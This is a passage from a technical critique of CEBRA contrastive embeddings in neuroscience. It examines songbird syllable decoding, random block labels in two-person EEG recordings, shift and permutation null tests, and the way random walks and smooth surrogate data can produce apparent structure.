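Gao compares CEBRA's 64.2% with the at most 36.7% obtained from spike counts in a single 10 ms window, and treats the two as having equal temporal resolution. If the encoder read 200 ms of activity for each point, the resolution was not equal. The single-bin encoder is the fairer match, and at 36.2% it does no better than the raw counts.

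Time-only training probably fails for a related reason. Most syllables are shorter than 200 ms, so at offset 20 the positive usually belongs to a different syllable from the reference, and training pulls their embeddings together. The loss axis for the time-only runs extends down to 5.6 nats, which is well below chance if Gao used batches of 512, so the encoders may well have learned something else, such as slow drift.

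The hybrid result is harder to explain. CEBRA's *Data Loading* describes the hybrid loader as combining two modes of the loader for continuous labels. The hybrid loader may therefore have treated syllable numbers as quantities, with syllable 3 closer to 4 than to 7, which would be a poor way to train an encoder on categories.

### The circle that survived reordering

The embedding trained on reordered syllables forms a circle at offsets 10 and 20. Gao reports that the syllables are arranged around the circle in song order, and suggests that CEBRA captured the transitions between syllables even from shuffled data.

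Gao's thesis contains a plausible explanation for how reordered data can still contain traces of the original order. In its other analyses, activity from roughly 20 to 50 ms before a syllable begins was the most informative about its identity, so the neurons may already be preparing the next syllable during the last few bins of the current one. Those bins carry the current syllable's label and move with it when Gao reorders the song. An encoder would tend to place them near the next syllable's cluster, and because the motif repeats, the chain of clusters would close into a ring. Gao mentions this overlap between adjacent syllables as a limitation of the data.

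One less interesting explanation for a round layout is that CEBRA puts its points on a sphere, which looks round from every side. That doesn't fully explain the layout, because in the plot for offset 20 one axis runs only from about −0.4 to 0.6 while the other two run from −1 to 1. The points seem to occupy a band around the sphere.

Unequal class sizes could produce such a band. *A Tale of Two Classes* (2025) reports that when two classes differ greatly in size, supervised contrastive training can crowd all the points into a small region. Gao's six main syllables have a much milder imbalance, with class sizes differing by a factor of about three at most, but syllables 3, 5 and 7 supply 69% of the negatives. These three repel one another most strongly, and three equal clusters on a sphere are farthest apart when they sit at 120° intervals around a great circle.

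This does not explain why the smaller syllables would lie on the circle. Suppose the three large clusters are tight and equally big, and the temperature is 1. A small cluster halfway between two of them is 60° from each and 180° from the third, so its repulsion term is proportional to $2e^{0.5}+e^{-1}\approx 3.67$. At a pole of the sphere, 90° from all three, the corresponding value is 3. Repulsion alone would therefore push the small syllables off the circle, so if they do lie on it between their neighbours in the song, something in the activity probably keeps them there.

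The order is also hard to get by chance. Without syllable 8, which has just 75 bins, there are six clusters, which can follow one another around a ring in 60 orders if direction and starting point don't matter. A match with the song would be decent evidence, but Gao judged the match from the plot and gives no measure of it. *Neural population dynamics in songbird RA and HVC during learned motor-vocal behavior* (2024) offers a better format for such a claim, with matrices of the mean distances between syllables in the latent space for four birds in one song nucleus and two in another.

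The encoder's window could also have reintroduced the song's natural order after training. Gao trained the encoder on 80% of the data and then used it to embed all of the data. If the song was in its natural order for the embedding, windows near the edge of a syllable again included part of its true neighbour, and the encoder may have placed those points between the two syllables' clusters. The thesis doesn't specify which order was used.

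### A run that would separate the explanations

A further run could test most of these possibilities together. It would train a five-bin encoder on reordered syllables, with windows that never cross a syllable boundary, and embed held-out syllables under the same restriction. It would number the syllables at random, in case the software treated the labels as quantities. To remove the effect of class size, it could set CEBRA's discrete-label loader to sample every label equally often.

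If the ring still followed the song, the order would have to come from activity within the syllables, as Gao's interpretation requires. A second run could then drop the last 30 ms of every syllable. If the order weakened, preparation for the next syllable would be the likely source. 97.5% of the segments last at least 80 ms, so they would still fill a five-bin window after the cut.

### How far the accuracies can be trusted

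The classifiers used embeddings of all the data, including the 80% on which Gao had trained the encoder with the syllable labels, so the 75.7% and 64.2% are not fully held-out accuracies. Neighbouring points from a twenty-bin encoder also share 19 of their 20 input bins, which could cause the kind of leakage discussed in the macaque section. But if the time-only encoders had equally wide windows, overlap alone cannot explain the high scores, because the time-only scores stayed near 25%.

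The sample-level shuffle is only a partial test for memorisation. Gao does not state whether the classifiers had to predict the true labels or the shuffled ones, and the test could detect an encoder that had memorised its training labels only if they predicted the shuffled ones. Labels that change at random every 10 ms are also much harder to memorise than wrong labels that last for a whole syllable. The same problem comes up with the block labels in the next section.

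Every accuracy appears to come from one training run on one bird. Gao set the number of training steps, from 5,000 to 50,000, by watching the loss, so the rows of the table may differ in training length as well as in labels. These limitations don't cast doubt on the gap between 64% and 27%, but they make the smaller differences, such as the one between time-only and hybrid training, hard to interpret.

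### Six samples under each shuffle

Suppose a bird sings three syllables, A, B and C, for two bins each. Lower-case letters stand for the activity in each bin and capitals for the labels. The last two columns count the bins that still have their true label, and the neighbouring pairs of activity bins that were also neighbours in the song. The second row corresponds to Gao's label-level shuffle and the fourth to the sample-level shuffle. With three equally common labels, random relabelling leaves two of the six bins correctly labelled on average.

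| Operation | Activity | Labels | True labels | Song neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a1 a2 b1 b2 c1 c2 | A A B B C C | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Move whole syllables with their labels | b1 b2 a1 a2 c1 c2 | B B A A C C | 6 of 6 | 3 of 5 |
| Move single bins with their labels | b2 a1 c1 a2 c2 b1 | B A C A C B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Permute labels over single bins | a1 a2 b1 b2 c1 c2 | B A C A C B | 2 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
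| Permute labels over whole syllables | a1 a2 b1 b2 c1 c2 | B B A A C C | 2 of 6 | 5 of 5 |

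## Random block labels in two-person EEG recordings

An encoder learns meaningless labels much more easily when they stay constant for a minute or more than when they change at random every 10 ms, as Gao's shuffled labels did. In a study of EEG recorded during conversations, CEBRA fit 30 random labels better (2.71 bits) than it fit the identity of the people talking. Shuffling the study's meaningful labels sample by sample reduced the fit to 0 bits.

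### Eight conversations and six sets of labels

For *Dyadic Neural Dynamics*, Mariya Glushanina and colleagues recorded EEG, the electrical activity measured at the scalp, from both partners in a conversation at once. They recruited 30 pairs and analysed eight. One partner told two personal stories, lasting six minutes in total, while the other listened and offered support, and then they swapped roles. Each participant wore a net of 64 electrodes and filled in a short questionnaire on autistic traits.

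The researchers filtered the signals to 0.1–45 Hz, reduced them to 250 samples per second and cut out bad segments by hand, removing the same segments from both partners' recordings. They reconstructed faulty channels by interpolation and removed bodily artefacts with independent component analysis, which splits a recording into separate sources. The CEBRA encoder took ten samples (40 ms) at a time as input and produced three-dimensional points.

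Five sets of labels describe the conversations, and the sixth set is random. The ceilings are calculated as if the labels in each set were equally common.

| What the label marks | Labels | Ceiling (bits) | Goodness of fit (bits) | Share of ceiling | After either shuffle (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair and half of the conversation | 16 | 4.00 | 3.13 | 78% | 0 |
| Pair | 8 | 3.00 | 2.61 | 87% | 0 |
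| Half of the conversation | 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99% | 0 |
| Partners' difference in autism score, unsigned | 4 | 2.00 | 1.89 | 95% | 0 |
| Partners' difference in autism score, signed | 7 | 2.81 | 2.44 | 87% | 0 |
| Random | 30 | 4.91 | 2.71 | 55% | not reported |

Glushanina and colleagues report goodness-of-fit values, including 3.13, that make sense as bits below chance, the unit that CEBRA uses. They describe goodness of fit as a proportion of variance explained, but a proportion cannot exceed 1.

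### Why the labels limit the score

Suppose that label $k$ covers a fraction $\pi_k$ of the recording. The positives share the reference's label, but CEBRA draws the negatives from the whole recording, so they include label $k$'s own samples in the proportion $\pi_k$. If $p(y|k)$ is the distribution of activity under label $k$ and $q(y)$ is the distribution over the whole recording, then

$$q(y)\ge \pi_k\,p(y|k),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p(y|k)}{q(y)}\le\frac{1}{\pi_k}.$$

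The best possible score is the average log of this likelihood ratio over positive pairs, by the result in the supplement to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. Averaging over the labels gives

$$G\le\sum_k \pi_k\log_2\frac{1}{\pi_k}=H,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the labels. The score reaches $H$ only if the activity always reveals the label. For $K$ equally common labels, $H=\log_2 K$.

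The ceilings are slightly inexact for two reasons. The formula assumes unlimited negatives, and with 512 of them a run with 30 labels could exceed its ceiling by about 0.04 bits. The recordings also differ in length, which lowers the ceilings. For seven of the pairs, Glushanina and colleagues list sample counts that correspond to between 4.3 and 8.7 minutes of clean data, and these differences lower the ceilings by only 0.04 bits.

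Comparing raw scores across label sets is therefore misleading. The labels for conversation half have the lowest score in the table, but that score is within about 1% of the maximum for two labels. The labels that combine pair and half have the highest score, but it is almost one bit below their maximum.

That shortfall probably comes from the embedding and its training. The half alone yields 0.99 bits and the pair alone 2.61. The two labels are independent, so the activity must carry at least 3.60 bits about them together, but the encoder trained on both reached only 3.13. One reason may be that the sphere has too little room. In three dimensions, the score cannot exceed roughly $\log_2(2/\tau)$ bits at low temperature $\tau$, however many labels there are. CEBRA adjusted the temperature during these runs, with a minimum of 0.1, so the limit was at most 4.32 bits. The encoder could not have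 reached 4.91 bits on thirty labels even if they were perfectly readable from the activity, so 55% understates how well it learned them.

### Thirty labels with no meaning

Glushanina and colleagues noticed that finer partitions of the data scored better. To test whether any fine partition would score well, they ran CEBRA with "30 equally spaced random labels". They report the mean score of 2.71 bits in one sentence and don't return to it in their discussion.

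The natural reading of the brief description is that the segments were contiguous and of equal length, each with its own label. The score supports this reading, because random labels that changed from sample to sample would have amounted to another label shuffle and should have scored about 0. If the 30 segments covered all eight recordings end to end, each would last about a minute and a half.

CEBRA scores 0 on meaningless labels shuffled sample by sample, but 2.71 on meaningless labels that each cover a long block. The scores differ because of how long each label lasts. The sample-level shuffle rules out that CEBRA finds structure in labels that change every 4 ms, but nobody would have suspected that as the explanation for its result on the original labels. The shuffle doesn't show whether the encoder learned anything about conversation, because CEBRA can learn long blocks whatever they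 stand for.

An encoder could reach 2.71 bits by recognising the recording alone. With eight recordings of equal length, each spans 3.75 segments, and knowing which pair a sample comes from would provide 2.83 bits about its segment. The random-label result therefore doesn't prove that the activity drifts within a session, but it undermines four of the five meaningful label sets, whose labels depend wholly or partly on which pair is talking. An encoder that recognises the eight recordings could learn the difference in autism score or the pair's place in the laboratory's calendar, because both are fixed for each pair.

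### What makes a block recognisable

Recordings differ in the participants' heads, the fit of the electrode nets and the quality of each contact. Within a recording, contacts change as the electrolyte dries, and people get tired or shift in their chairs. According to the review *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026), trials close in time share slow drifts, fluctuating impedance (the electrical resistance of the contacts) and background brain state, among other things.

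Data cleaning can also add a signature to a recording, because removing a component or interpolating a channel makes the channels linearly dependent. If Glushanina and colleagues cleaned each recording separately, as is usual, each would have its own dependencies, and an encoder could in principle identify the recording from a single sample.

The 0.1 Hz filter removes voltage changes that unfold over minutes, but it does not remove slow drift in the size of faster fluctuations or in how the channels vary together.

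Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, tested how accurately a decoder can classify samples using such signatures by recording from ten watermelons. They recorded each melon for over an hour with a 64-channel cap, cut the recording into 40 blocks of 50 half-second samples, and labeled each block with an image category, copying the design of a well-known experiment on human vision. A small neural network identified the assigned category for 88.8% of the test samples, against 2.5% by chance. On recordings of people listening to speech, with equally irrelevant labels, its accuracy was 69.8%.

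They also trained a network with an InfoNCE loss to match the melons' signals to the images the melons had supposedly watched. It picked the right one out of 40 in 90.2% of cases. In all these tests, they had spread samples from the same block over the training and test sets. When they kept whole blocks apart, in a version with four emotion labels that each covered several blocks, accuracy on the melons was 24.7%, and chance was 25%. Filtering didn't help, since high accuracy was possible in any frequency band.

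Researchers disagree about how much this matters in human recordings. Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020), in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, argue that temporal correlations in EEG last for seconds rather than minutes. In their own test with block-level labels on randomly ordered images, the correlations raised accuracy by less than 10%, compared with about 50% in the critics' experiment, which they consider badly designed. The watermelon recordings show that block signatures alone can be enough, but they can't show what share of a human result comes from them, and that share will differ between laboratories. For the conversation data, a random-label run measured the effect on the same recordings, and it was large.

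A decoder's errors can also reveal this problem. *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which participants wrote all the repetitions of a letter in one block. The decoder tended to confuse letters that are next to each other in the alphabet, such as f and g, more than their shapes would explain. If the participants went through the alphabet in order, they also wrote those letters close together in time.

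### Speaker and listener, or first half and second half

Glushanina and colleagues interpret the two-label set as speaker and listener roles. Its labels are 0 before the swap and 1 after it, so they also mark the first and second halves of the session. The 0.99 bits could come from the roles, drying electrodes or growing fatigue. They could also come from the jaw and face muscles used in speaking, which produce electrical signals that may partly remain after cleaning.

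The study's other controls don't separate these possibilities. One tested whether CEBRA had learned the joints left where the researchers removed bad segments from both partners' recordings at the same moments. They added random 50 ms cuts so that the joints no longer lined up, and the scores changed by at most 0.013 bits. This is decent evidence against that explanation, but the cuts leave every block in place. Another control removed channels the researchers associated with speech and listening, and the score for the halves fell only from 0.988 to 0.979. They suggest that the brain represents social interaction broadly, but a signature of the electrodes or the session would be just as broad.

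Training on all pairs but one and testing on the pair left out is more informative, because the encoder was not trained on data from that pair's electrodes. Glushanina and colleagues did this for the two halves, with five training runs for each of seven pairs. Mean goodness of fit was 0.314 ± 0.319 bits for the three pairs of women and 0.126 ± 0.491 bits for the four mixed pairs. Both are far below the 0.99 bits from the full dataset, so much of what the encoder learned from that dataset was specific to the recordings.

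The researchers interpret the difference between the groups as a possible effect of gender. The difference is based on seven pairs, and the mixed group's mean is positive only because of one pair with 0.740 bits. The other three mixed pairs are below zero. Of the 35 ways to pick three of the seven pairs, 10 give a mean at least as high as the women's, so the p-value is 0.29.

### High decoding beside a poor fit

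In the same test, a five-nearest-neighbor decoder scored 0.956 for the pairs of women and 0.854 for the mixed pairs. These scores seem oddly high given that the fit is barely above chance.

Part of the answer is that the loss penalizes misplaced points heavily. Suppose the encoder puts the two halves in tight clusters at opposite poles of the sphere and the temperature is 0.4. The score is 0.99 bits with no errors, but it drops to 0.31 bits if 5% of the points from each half land in the wrong cluster, and it is slightly negative at 8%.

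That can't account for every pair. One mixed pair had a mean fit of −0.018 bits but a decoding score of 0.995, probably because the decoder trained on points from the held-out pair itself. Neighbouring samples are 4 ms apart and share nine of the encoder's ten inputs, so the decoder could succeed by finding a neighbour, without using anything learned from other pairs. Training the decoder only on the other pairs' embeddings would remove this shortcut.

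Several of the reported "accuracies" are negative, so they need careful interpretation. After the shuffles, they range from −0.88 to −1.38. According to CEBRA's *Decoders* documentation page, the decoder's scoring function returns R², and the reported values fit this well. As with a single neighbour in the rat data, predictions that vary as much as the true labels but are unrelated to them give an R² of about −1, which is the value reported for two shuffled labels. With 16 labels, five neighbours often produce a tied vote. If ties go to the lowest label number, as in scikit-learn, the predictions are biased and the expected R² is about −1.34, close to the −1.37 and −1.38 in the study's tables.

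The scores near 1 on real data are then also R² values, calculated on mostly arbitrary label numbers. For two equally common labels, R² equals one minus four times the error rate, so a score of 0.854 would mean errors on 3.7% of samples, compared with 14.6% if the score were accuracy. It is unclear which error rate applies to the held-out pairs.

### How often slow signals agree by accident

Two signals that both change slowly will often seem related when they are not. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recalls a satirical demonstration from 2021, in which 70% of the neurons in mouse recordings correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated the problem with ten slowly drifting neurons over 200 trials. He paired them with an unrelated variable, which either switched between two values every 50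 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. Several standard methods found relationships that did not exist:

| Method | False positives, switching variable | False positives, drifting variable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, random trials held out | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation, contiguous trials held out | 54% | 92% |
| Cross-validation, training only on earlier trials | 1% | 61% |
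| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

In cross-validation, a false positive occurs when the neurons improve predictions on the test trials, so holding out contiguous stretches does not prevent false positives within a single session. Harris defines a genuine correlation as one that would recur if the experimenter repeated the whole session. Each null below is meant to approximate those repetitions from limited data.

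### Sliding the labels

In the simplest block-preserving null, the researcher shifts the labels circularly by a random amount and trains a new encoder. For this to be valid, the statistics must not depend on the time since the session began (stationarity), and Harris points out that the sequence must also be as likely in its wrapped form as in its original form. A drifting signal usually ends at a different level from where it started, so wrapping creates a jump that makes prediction worse. The real data then outperform the shifted data too often. In his simulations, circular shifts produced many more false positives than linear ones.

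When a participant speaks in one half of a session and listens in the other, sliding the labels by a quarter of the session puts one label in the middle and the other at both ends. The state of the electrodes differs most between the two ends, so an encoder trained on the shifted labels has to group dissimilar samples. An encoder trained on the real labels only has to separate early samples from late ones. It could easily score higher even if speaking and listening had no effect on the brain.

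Circular shifts are more useful when the variable changes quickly. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) decodes which of several voices a listener is attending to, and one of its controls shifts the EEG by at least two seconds relative to the speech. This preserves the trial's identity but breaks the match to the sound, because speech changes within fractions of a second. A second control substitutes EEG from another trial by the same listener. The decoder stays at chance in both. The paper notes that earlier classifiers with 95–97% accuracy fell to near chance when training and test data came from different trials. Both controls test what a trained decoder relies on, because they alter its EEG input without refitting it.

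The linear shift avoids wrapping. The researcher trains an encoder on the central stretch of the labels and the simultaneous activity, then slides the window of activity by one to $N$ steps in each direction, retraining each time with the same central labels. Let $m$ be the number of the $2N+1$ scores that are at least as high as the unshifted score, counting that score itself. The test rejects independence at level $\alpha$ if $m\le\alpha(N+1)$. With $N=19$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the test requires training 39 encoders and rejects independence only if the unshifted one scores higher than all the others.

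*A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) gives a short proof of why the bound uses $N+1$ and not $2N+1$. Call a position a winner if its score is the highest within $N$ steps on either side. Two winners can't lie within $N$ steps of each other, so any $N+1$ consecutive positions contain at most one. If the sequence of scores is stationary, every position is equally likely to be a winner, so the unshifted position wins with probability at most $1/(N+1)$. Treating the 39 scores ($N = 19$) as interchangeable would give a p-value of 0.026, but the proof only guarantees 0.05.

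Shifting loses data at the margins and assumes that the shifted series is stationary. Drift with no preferred direction is compatible with this assumption, but electrodes that dry out in every session violate it, as do conversations that always switch roles at the midpoint. Harris found only 1.9% false positives when he shifted a non-stationary switching variable, but he warns that this gives no general guarantee. If roles switch only once per session, the shifts would also have to be minutes long to change many labels, which would leave little data in the middle.

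### Permuting blocks and swapping sessions

Block permutation cuts the label sequence wherever the label changes, reorders the pieces and pairs the new sequence with the unchanged activity. A new encoder then trains on each arrangement. The method assumes that every order was equally likely, which is true if the experimenter randomised the order of equally long blocks. The method fails if the order was fixed and the recording drifted in a consistent direction.

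Permuting discrete labels across blocks also fails when every block has its own label. If the blocks are equally long, the permutation only renames them, which makes no difference to CEBRA. For the eight pairs with eight labels, every null run would repeat the real run, apart from small differences in block length and random variation in training. Each null run would score about 2.61 bits, so the test could never reject the null hypothesis.

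Permutation is more useful for labels that recur in several recordings. To test the autism scores, one would randomly reassign the eight unsigned differences among the pairs and retrain. The encoder can distinguish the pairs, so most of these arrangements would probably also score close to 1.89 bits. A statistic that is near its maximum in both real and null runs has almost no power, so it should be computed on pairs left out of training.

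The equivalent for the two halves is to flip a coin for each pair and swap that pair's labels on heads. Eight pairs give 256 arrangements, or 128 if swapping the two labels in every pair makes no difference. If the true labels scored higher than all the other arrangements on held-out pairs, that would show that the halves differ in a consistent way across pairs. Either the change of roles or drying electrodes could produce such a difference.

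Swapping labels between sessions, which Harris calls session permutation, pairs the activity from each session with the complete label sequence from another. This preserves the smoothness of both without introducing a seam, and it does not require stationarity. It does assume the sessions are independent repetitions of the same experiment. Harris recommends using at least five sessions, which can be arranged in 120 ways. The test can mislead if recording quality and behaviour both get worse from one session to the next, because real pairs of activity and labels will then match better than swapped ones for reasons unrelated to the neural code.

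The labels from eight conversations could be arranged in 40,320 ways, but the role labels follow the same order in every session, so swapping them between sessions changes only where the midpoint falls. Swapping would suit a variable that changes differently in each conversation, such as the loudness of the speaker's voice.

The most dependable test in Harris's simulations needs a randomised schedule. The researcher uses the original random rule to generate new label sequences for imaginary sessions, called pseudosessions, and trains an encoder on each. The test is valid however the activity drifts, because its validity depends only on the known rule. Glushanina and colleagues could have used this test if they had switched the roles several times at random moments. With one switch at a fixed point, every pseudosession would have the same labels as the real session.

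## Random walks and other synthetic data under time-only training

Time-only training treats samples close in time as positive pairs, so it can fit any slowly changing signal. Even a random walk gives a good fit and a continuous path. It helps to know how good a fit smoothness alone can produce before judging a time-only embedding.

### How many bits smoothness is worth

One of the simplest smooth signals is a first-order autoregressive process, or AR(1), in which each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

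$$x_{t+1}=\varphi x_t+\varepsilon_t$$

If $\varphi$ lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is Gaussian, the process settles into a stationary state, in which its mean and variance stay constant. Samples $\Delta$ bins apart then have a correlation of $\varphi^{\Delta}$.

The positives follow the distribution of $x_{t+\Delta}$ once $x_t$ is known, and the negatives follow the distribution over the whole recording. The average divergence between these two, which limits the goodness of fit, is the mutual information, the number of bits that one sample provides about the other. Knowing $x_t$ multiplies the variance of $x_{t+\Delta}$ by $1-\varphi^{2\Delta}$, and each halving of a Gaussian's variance removes half a bit of uncertainty, so

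$$G\le-\tfrac12\log_2\left(1-\varphi^{2\Delta}\right).$$

With $\varphi=0.99$ and $\Delta=10$, 18% of the variance remains unexplained and the limit is 1.23 bits. The limits of independent channels add, so three channels allow 3.69 bits, more than the 3.13 bits of the best-scoring labels in the EEG study. A time shuffle makes the samples independent, which reduces the limit to zero. A recording that contains only three independent, slowly drifting channels could therefore score well above its time shuffle.

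The table gives the limit per channel, in bits, at an offset of ten bins. The memory is the time the correlation takes to fall to 37%, assuming 25 ms bins.

| $\varphi$ | Memory | One-bin encoder | Ten-bin encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.24 s | 0.09 | 1.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.49 s | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| 0.99 | 2.5 s | 1.23 | 2.83 |
| 0.999 | 25 s | 2.83 | 4.48 |

The last column matches the ten-bin receptive field and offset of ten that *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis* lists for the rat recordings. With these settings, the positive's window starts in the bin right after the reference's window ends. In an AR(1) process, the latest value contains all the past's information about the future, so the two windows share as much information as two adjacent bins do. Spike counts also contain noise that is independent from bin to bin, which lowers all these numbers.

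For a one-bin encoder, a channel that drifts over 25 seconds provides almost nine times as many bits as one that changes over half a second. So if the output has only a few dimensions, training will tend to fill them with the slowest signals in the recording, whether they come from the brain or the electrodes.

### What a limited encoder can reach

These limits assume an encoder that can produce any similarity score, but CEBRA usually places its outputs on a sphere, which restricts the scores. In three dimensions at temperature $\tau$, the highest possible goodness of fit is $1/\tau-\ln(\tau\sinh(1/\tau))$ nats, which requires points spread evenly over the sphere and positives that coincide with their references. This limit is 1.21 bits at a temperature of 1 and 0.59 bits at 2.25, the temperature of the time-only rat models in the comparison of methods. A fit close to the limit would look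 the same whether the recording contained three slow channels or thirty, so goodness of fit is a poor statistic for comparing a recording with its surrogates at high temperatures.

CEBRA can also score similarity by the negative squared distance between points, without confining them to a sphere. An encoder that only copies and suitably rescales an AR(1) channel then reaches 1.20 of the 1.23 bits. With three channels and three output dimensions, copying reaches 3.61 of 3.69 bits. So for this kind of data, a rescaled copy of the random path is a nearly optimal embedding, and its continuity reflects only the continuity of the input.

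The true limit is unknown for a real recording. Schneider and colleagues point out that it can't be estimated for time-only training, because the estimate would require the conditional distribution of the underlying latents. It can be estimated for synthetic data, because the researcher chose that distribution. One can therefore train on an AR(1) process first and measure how much of the known information the encoder captures at the chosen temperature, window and number of training steps.

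### Random walks and the arches they leave in PCA

A true random walk has $\varphi=1$. Its variance keeps growing, so it isn't stationary, and the formula above gives infinity. In a finite recording, the limit depends on the length. Over a walk of $T$ steps, the values have an expected variance of $T/6$ squared steps around their mean, while the difference between the positive and the reference has a variance of $\Delta$. Treating the visited values as Gaussian gives a rough limit of $\tfrac12\log_2(T/6\Delta)$ bits per channel. That is about 4.8 bits for 20 minutes of 25 ms bins and an offset of ten, and a recording four times as long adds one bit. A random-walk null therefore has to be as long as the real recording.

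More is known about how random walks behave under principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* that the components of a long random walk are cosines when the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps. In so many dimensions the steps are almost perpendicular, so the similarity of two time points depends only on how many steps they share. Component $k$ then follows $k$ half-cycles of a cosine over the whole walk.

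Component $k$ accounts for $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. These two form a parabola when plotted against each other, and other pairs form looping figures called Lissajous curves. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions closely matched the prediction. Adding up random steps can therefore produce curves that look like an orderly progression through states.

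The same derivation shows how a ring can arise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein use a matrix that approximates the ordinary random walk and exactly describes a closed one, which ends where it began. The matrix's eigenvectors come in pairs, a sine and a cosine of equal frequency and variance, so the first two components of a closed random walk trace a circle and together account for 61% of the variance. If a researcher averages activity over laps that start and end in the same state, smoothness and the return to the start may be enough to produce a ring in PCA.

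These results do not automatically transfer to contrastive embeddings. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, whereas the InfoNCE loss depends on how well the encoder can tell positives from negatives, so a small but predictable signal can matter more than a large noisy one. The encoder is also nonlinear, and the theorem requires more dimensions than steps, while the rat recordings have at most 120 neurons and tens of thousands of bins. Still, the squared distance between two points in a high-dimensional random walk is nearly proportional to the time between them. This is a property of the data themselves, so any method flexible enough to use it can infer the passage of time from the activity.

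A random walk and an AR(1) process can give visibly different nulls. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a high-dimensional AR(1) process started at its mean behaves like a random walk for roughly $1/(1-\varphi^2)$ steps, or about 50 steps when $\varphi=0.99$, and then wanders around a sphere of fixed radius. In their simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves expected of a random walk were almost perfect at $\varphi=0.9999$, began to deviate at 0.999 and were unrecognisable at 0.9. An AR(1) null with short memory may therefore produce a tangle where a random walk produces clean arches, and a recording with a clean arch would stand out from the AR(1) null but not from the random walk.

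The theorem's conditions fit artificial networks better. In a transformer, each layer adds its update to the output of the previous one, so the activations form a running sum over a few dozen layers in thousands of dimensions. The LessWrong post *the purposeful drunkard* argues that random-walk behaviour from layer to layer means one has found no pattern in how the network processes the data. For the same reason, a smooth arc through the layers in a PCA plot is weak evidence of staged processing.

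### Smooth signals in general

Random walks are one case of a broader effect in which PCA turns smooth signals, and brief signals shifted in time relative to each other, into oscillating components even if nothing in the data oscillates. Shinn demonstrated this effect, and Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss it in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*. They add that jPCA, a method designed to find rotations in neural activity, has found rotations that do not exist. Their only comment on contrastive methods is that the results depend on the choice of positive and negative pairs. Shinn's result by itself doesn't establish what a contrastive encoder would do.

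For time-shifted signals there is a reason to expect some of the effect to carry over. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a simple example in which every neuron responds with the same bell-shaped signal $z(t)$, but the researchers recorded the neurons in different sessions, so neuron $i$ is shifted by a small time $\tau_i$. Its response is approximately

$$y_i(t)\approx a_i z(t)+a_i\tau_i z'(t),$$

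where $a_i$ is the neuron's response strength. The population now varies along two directions, one following the signal and the other its rate of change. As the signal rises and falls, its rate of change is first positive and then negative, so the path leaves the origin on one side and returns on the other, forming a loop. The loop is in the pooled data before any analysis, so a contrastive encoder could find it too. It might even make the loop rounder than PCA does, because the InfoNCE loss does not penalise enlarging a weak direction that helps to identify positives. Recording all the neurons at once removes the shifts between sessions.

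### When paired windows share bins

A time shuffle should give zero, but it won't if the offset is shorter than the encoder's receptive field. Suppose the data are pure noise, independent from bin to bin, and the encoder reads ten bins with an offset of one. If the reference's window covers bins 1 to 10, the positive's window covers bins 2 to 11, and they have nine bins in common. An encoder that just averages its window produces two outputs with a correlation of 0.9, which allows

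$$-\tfrac12\log_2(1-0.9^2)=1.20\text{ bits}$$

per channel, almost as much as the slow AR(1) channel offered to a one-bin encoder. A weighted average shaped like half a sine wave raises the correlation to 0.96 and the limit to 1.83 bits. A nonlinear encoder could in principle go much further, since two windows that contain the same nine random numbers are almost certainly a positive pair.

For a plain average over $w$ bins, the correlation is $1-\Delta/w$ for offsets $\Delta$ below $w$. With ten bins, the limit drops to 0.21 bits at an offset of five, less than 0.01 bits at nine, and zero from ten onwards. Shuffling the bins before training does not remove this correlation, because the encoder forms its windows from the shuffled sequence and neighbouring windows still overlap.

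The rat settings just avoid this overlap. For Neuropixels recordings from mouse visual cortex, however, Schneider and colleagues list a receptive field of 40 bins and an offset of ten, so if they used these settings for time-only training, the two windows in each positive pair shared 30 of their 40 bins. Averaging alone would then yield up to 0.60 bits per channel from noise. The overlap wouldn't matter for their label-supervised models, which use the offset only to measure changes in the label. If separate showings of the film follow the same path in a time-only embedding, overlap can't explain the similarity, because each window lasts a third of a second and the film lasts 30 seconds.

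Smoothing has the same effect as overlap. Independent noise smoothed like the monkey recordings would give a one-bin encoder about 2.5 bits per channel at an offset of 10 ms. Shuffling the smoothed activity removes this contribution from the null, which makes the real data look better than they should. Shuffling the raw counts and then smoothing them keeps it. The shuffle still breaks up trials and laps, so what remains in the null comes from the preprocessing and the window.

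An encoder can also score above zero on time-shuffled data because it memorised which samples follow each other. Scoring the trained encoder on a new stretch of shuffled data distinguishes memorisation from overlap and smoothing, because memorised pairs don't help there, while overlap and smoothing raise the score as much as before.

### Recipes for smooth surrogates

Each way of making surrogate data corresponds to a hypothesis about where the structure comes from.

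| Surrogate | Recipe | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | Add up random steps with the same covariance across channels as the recording's steps | The activity wanders and has no preferred state |
| Autoregressive fit | Predict each sample linearly from the previous one, then simulate with random errors | The activity has a short, linear memory |
| Phase randomisation | Split each channel into sine waves, give each wave a random phase, add them up again | The activity is a stationary, linear Gaussian process with this mix of frequencies |
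| Covariance matching | Draw random data with the recording's covariances across time, neurons and conditions | The structure follows from smoothness, correlated neurons and tuning |

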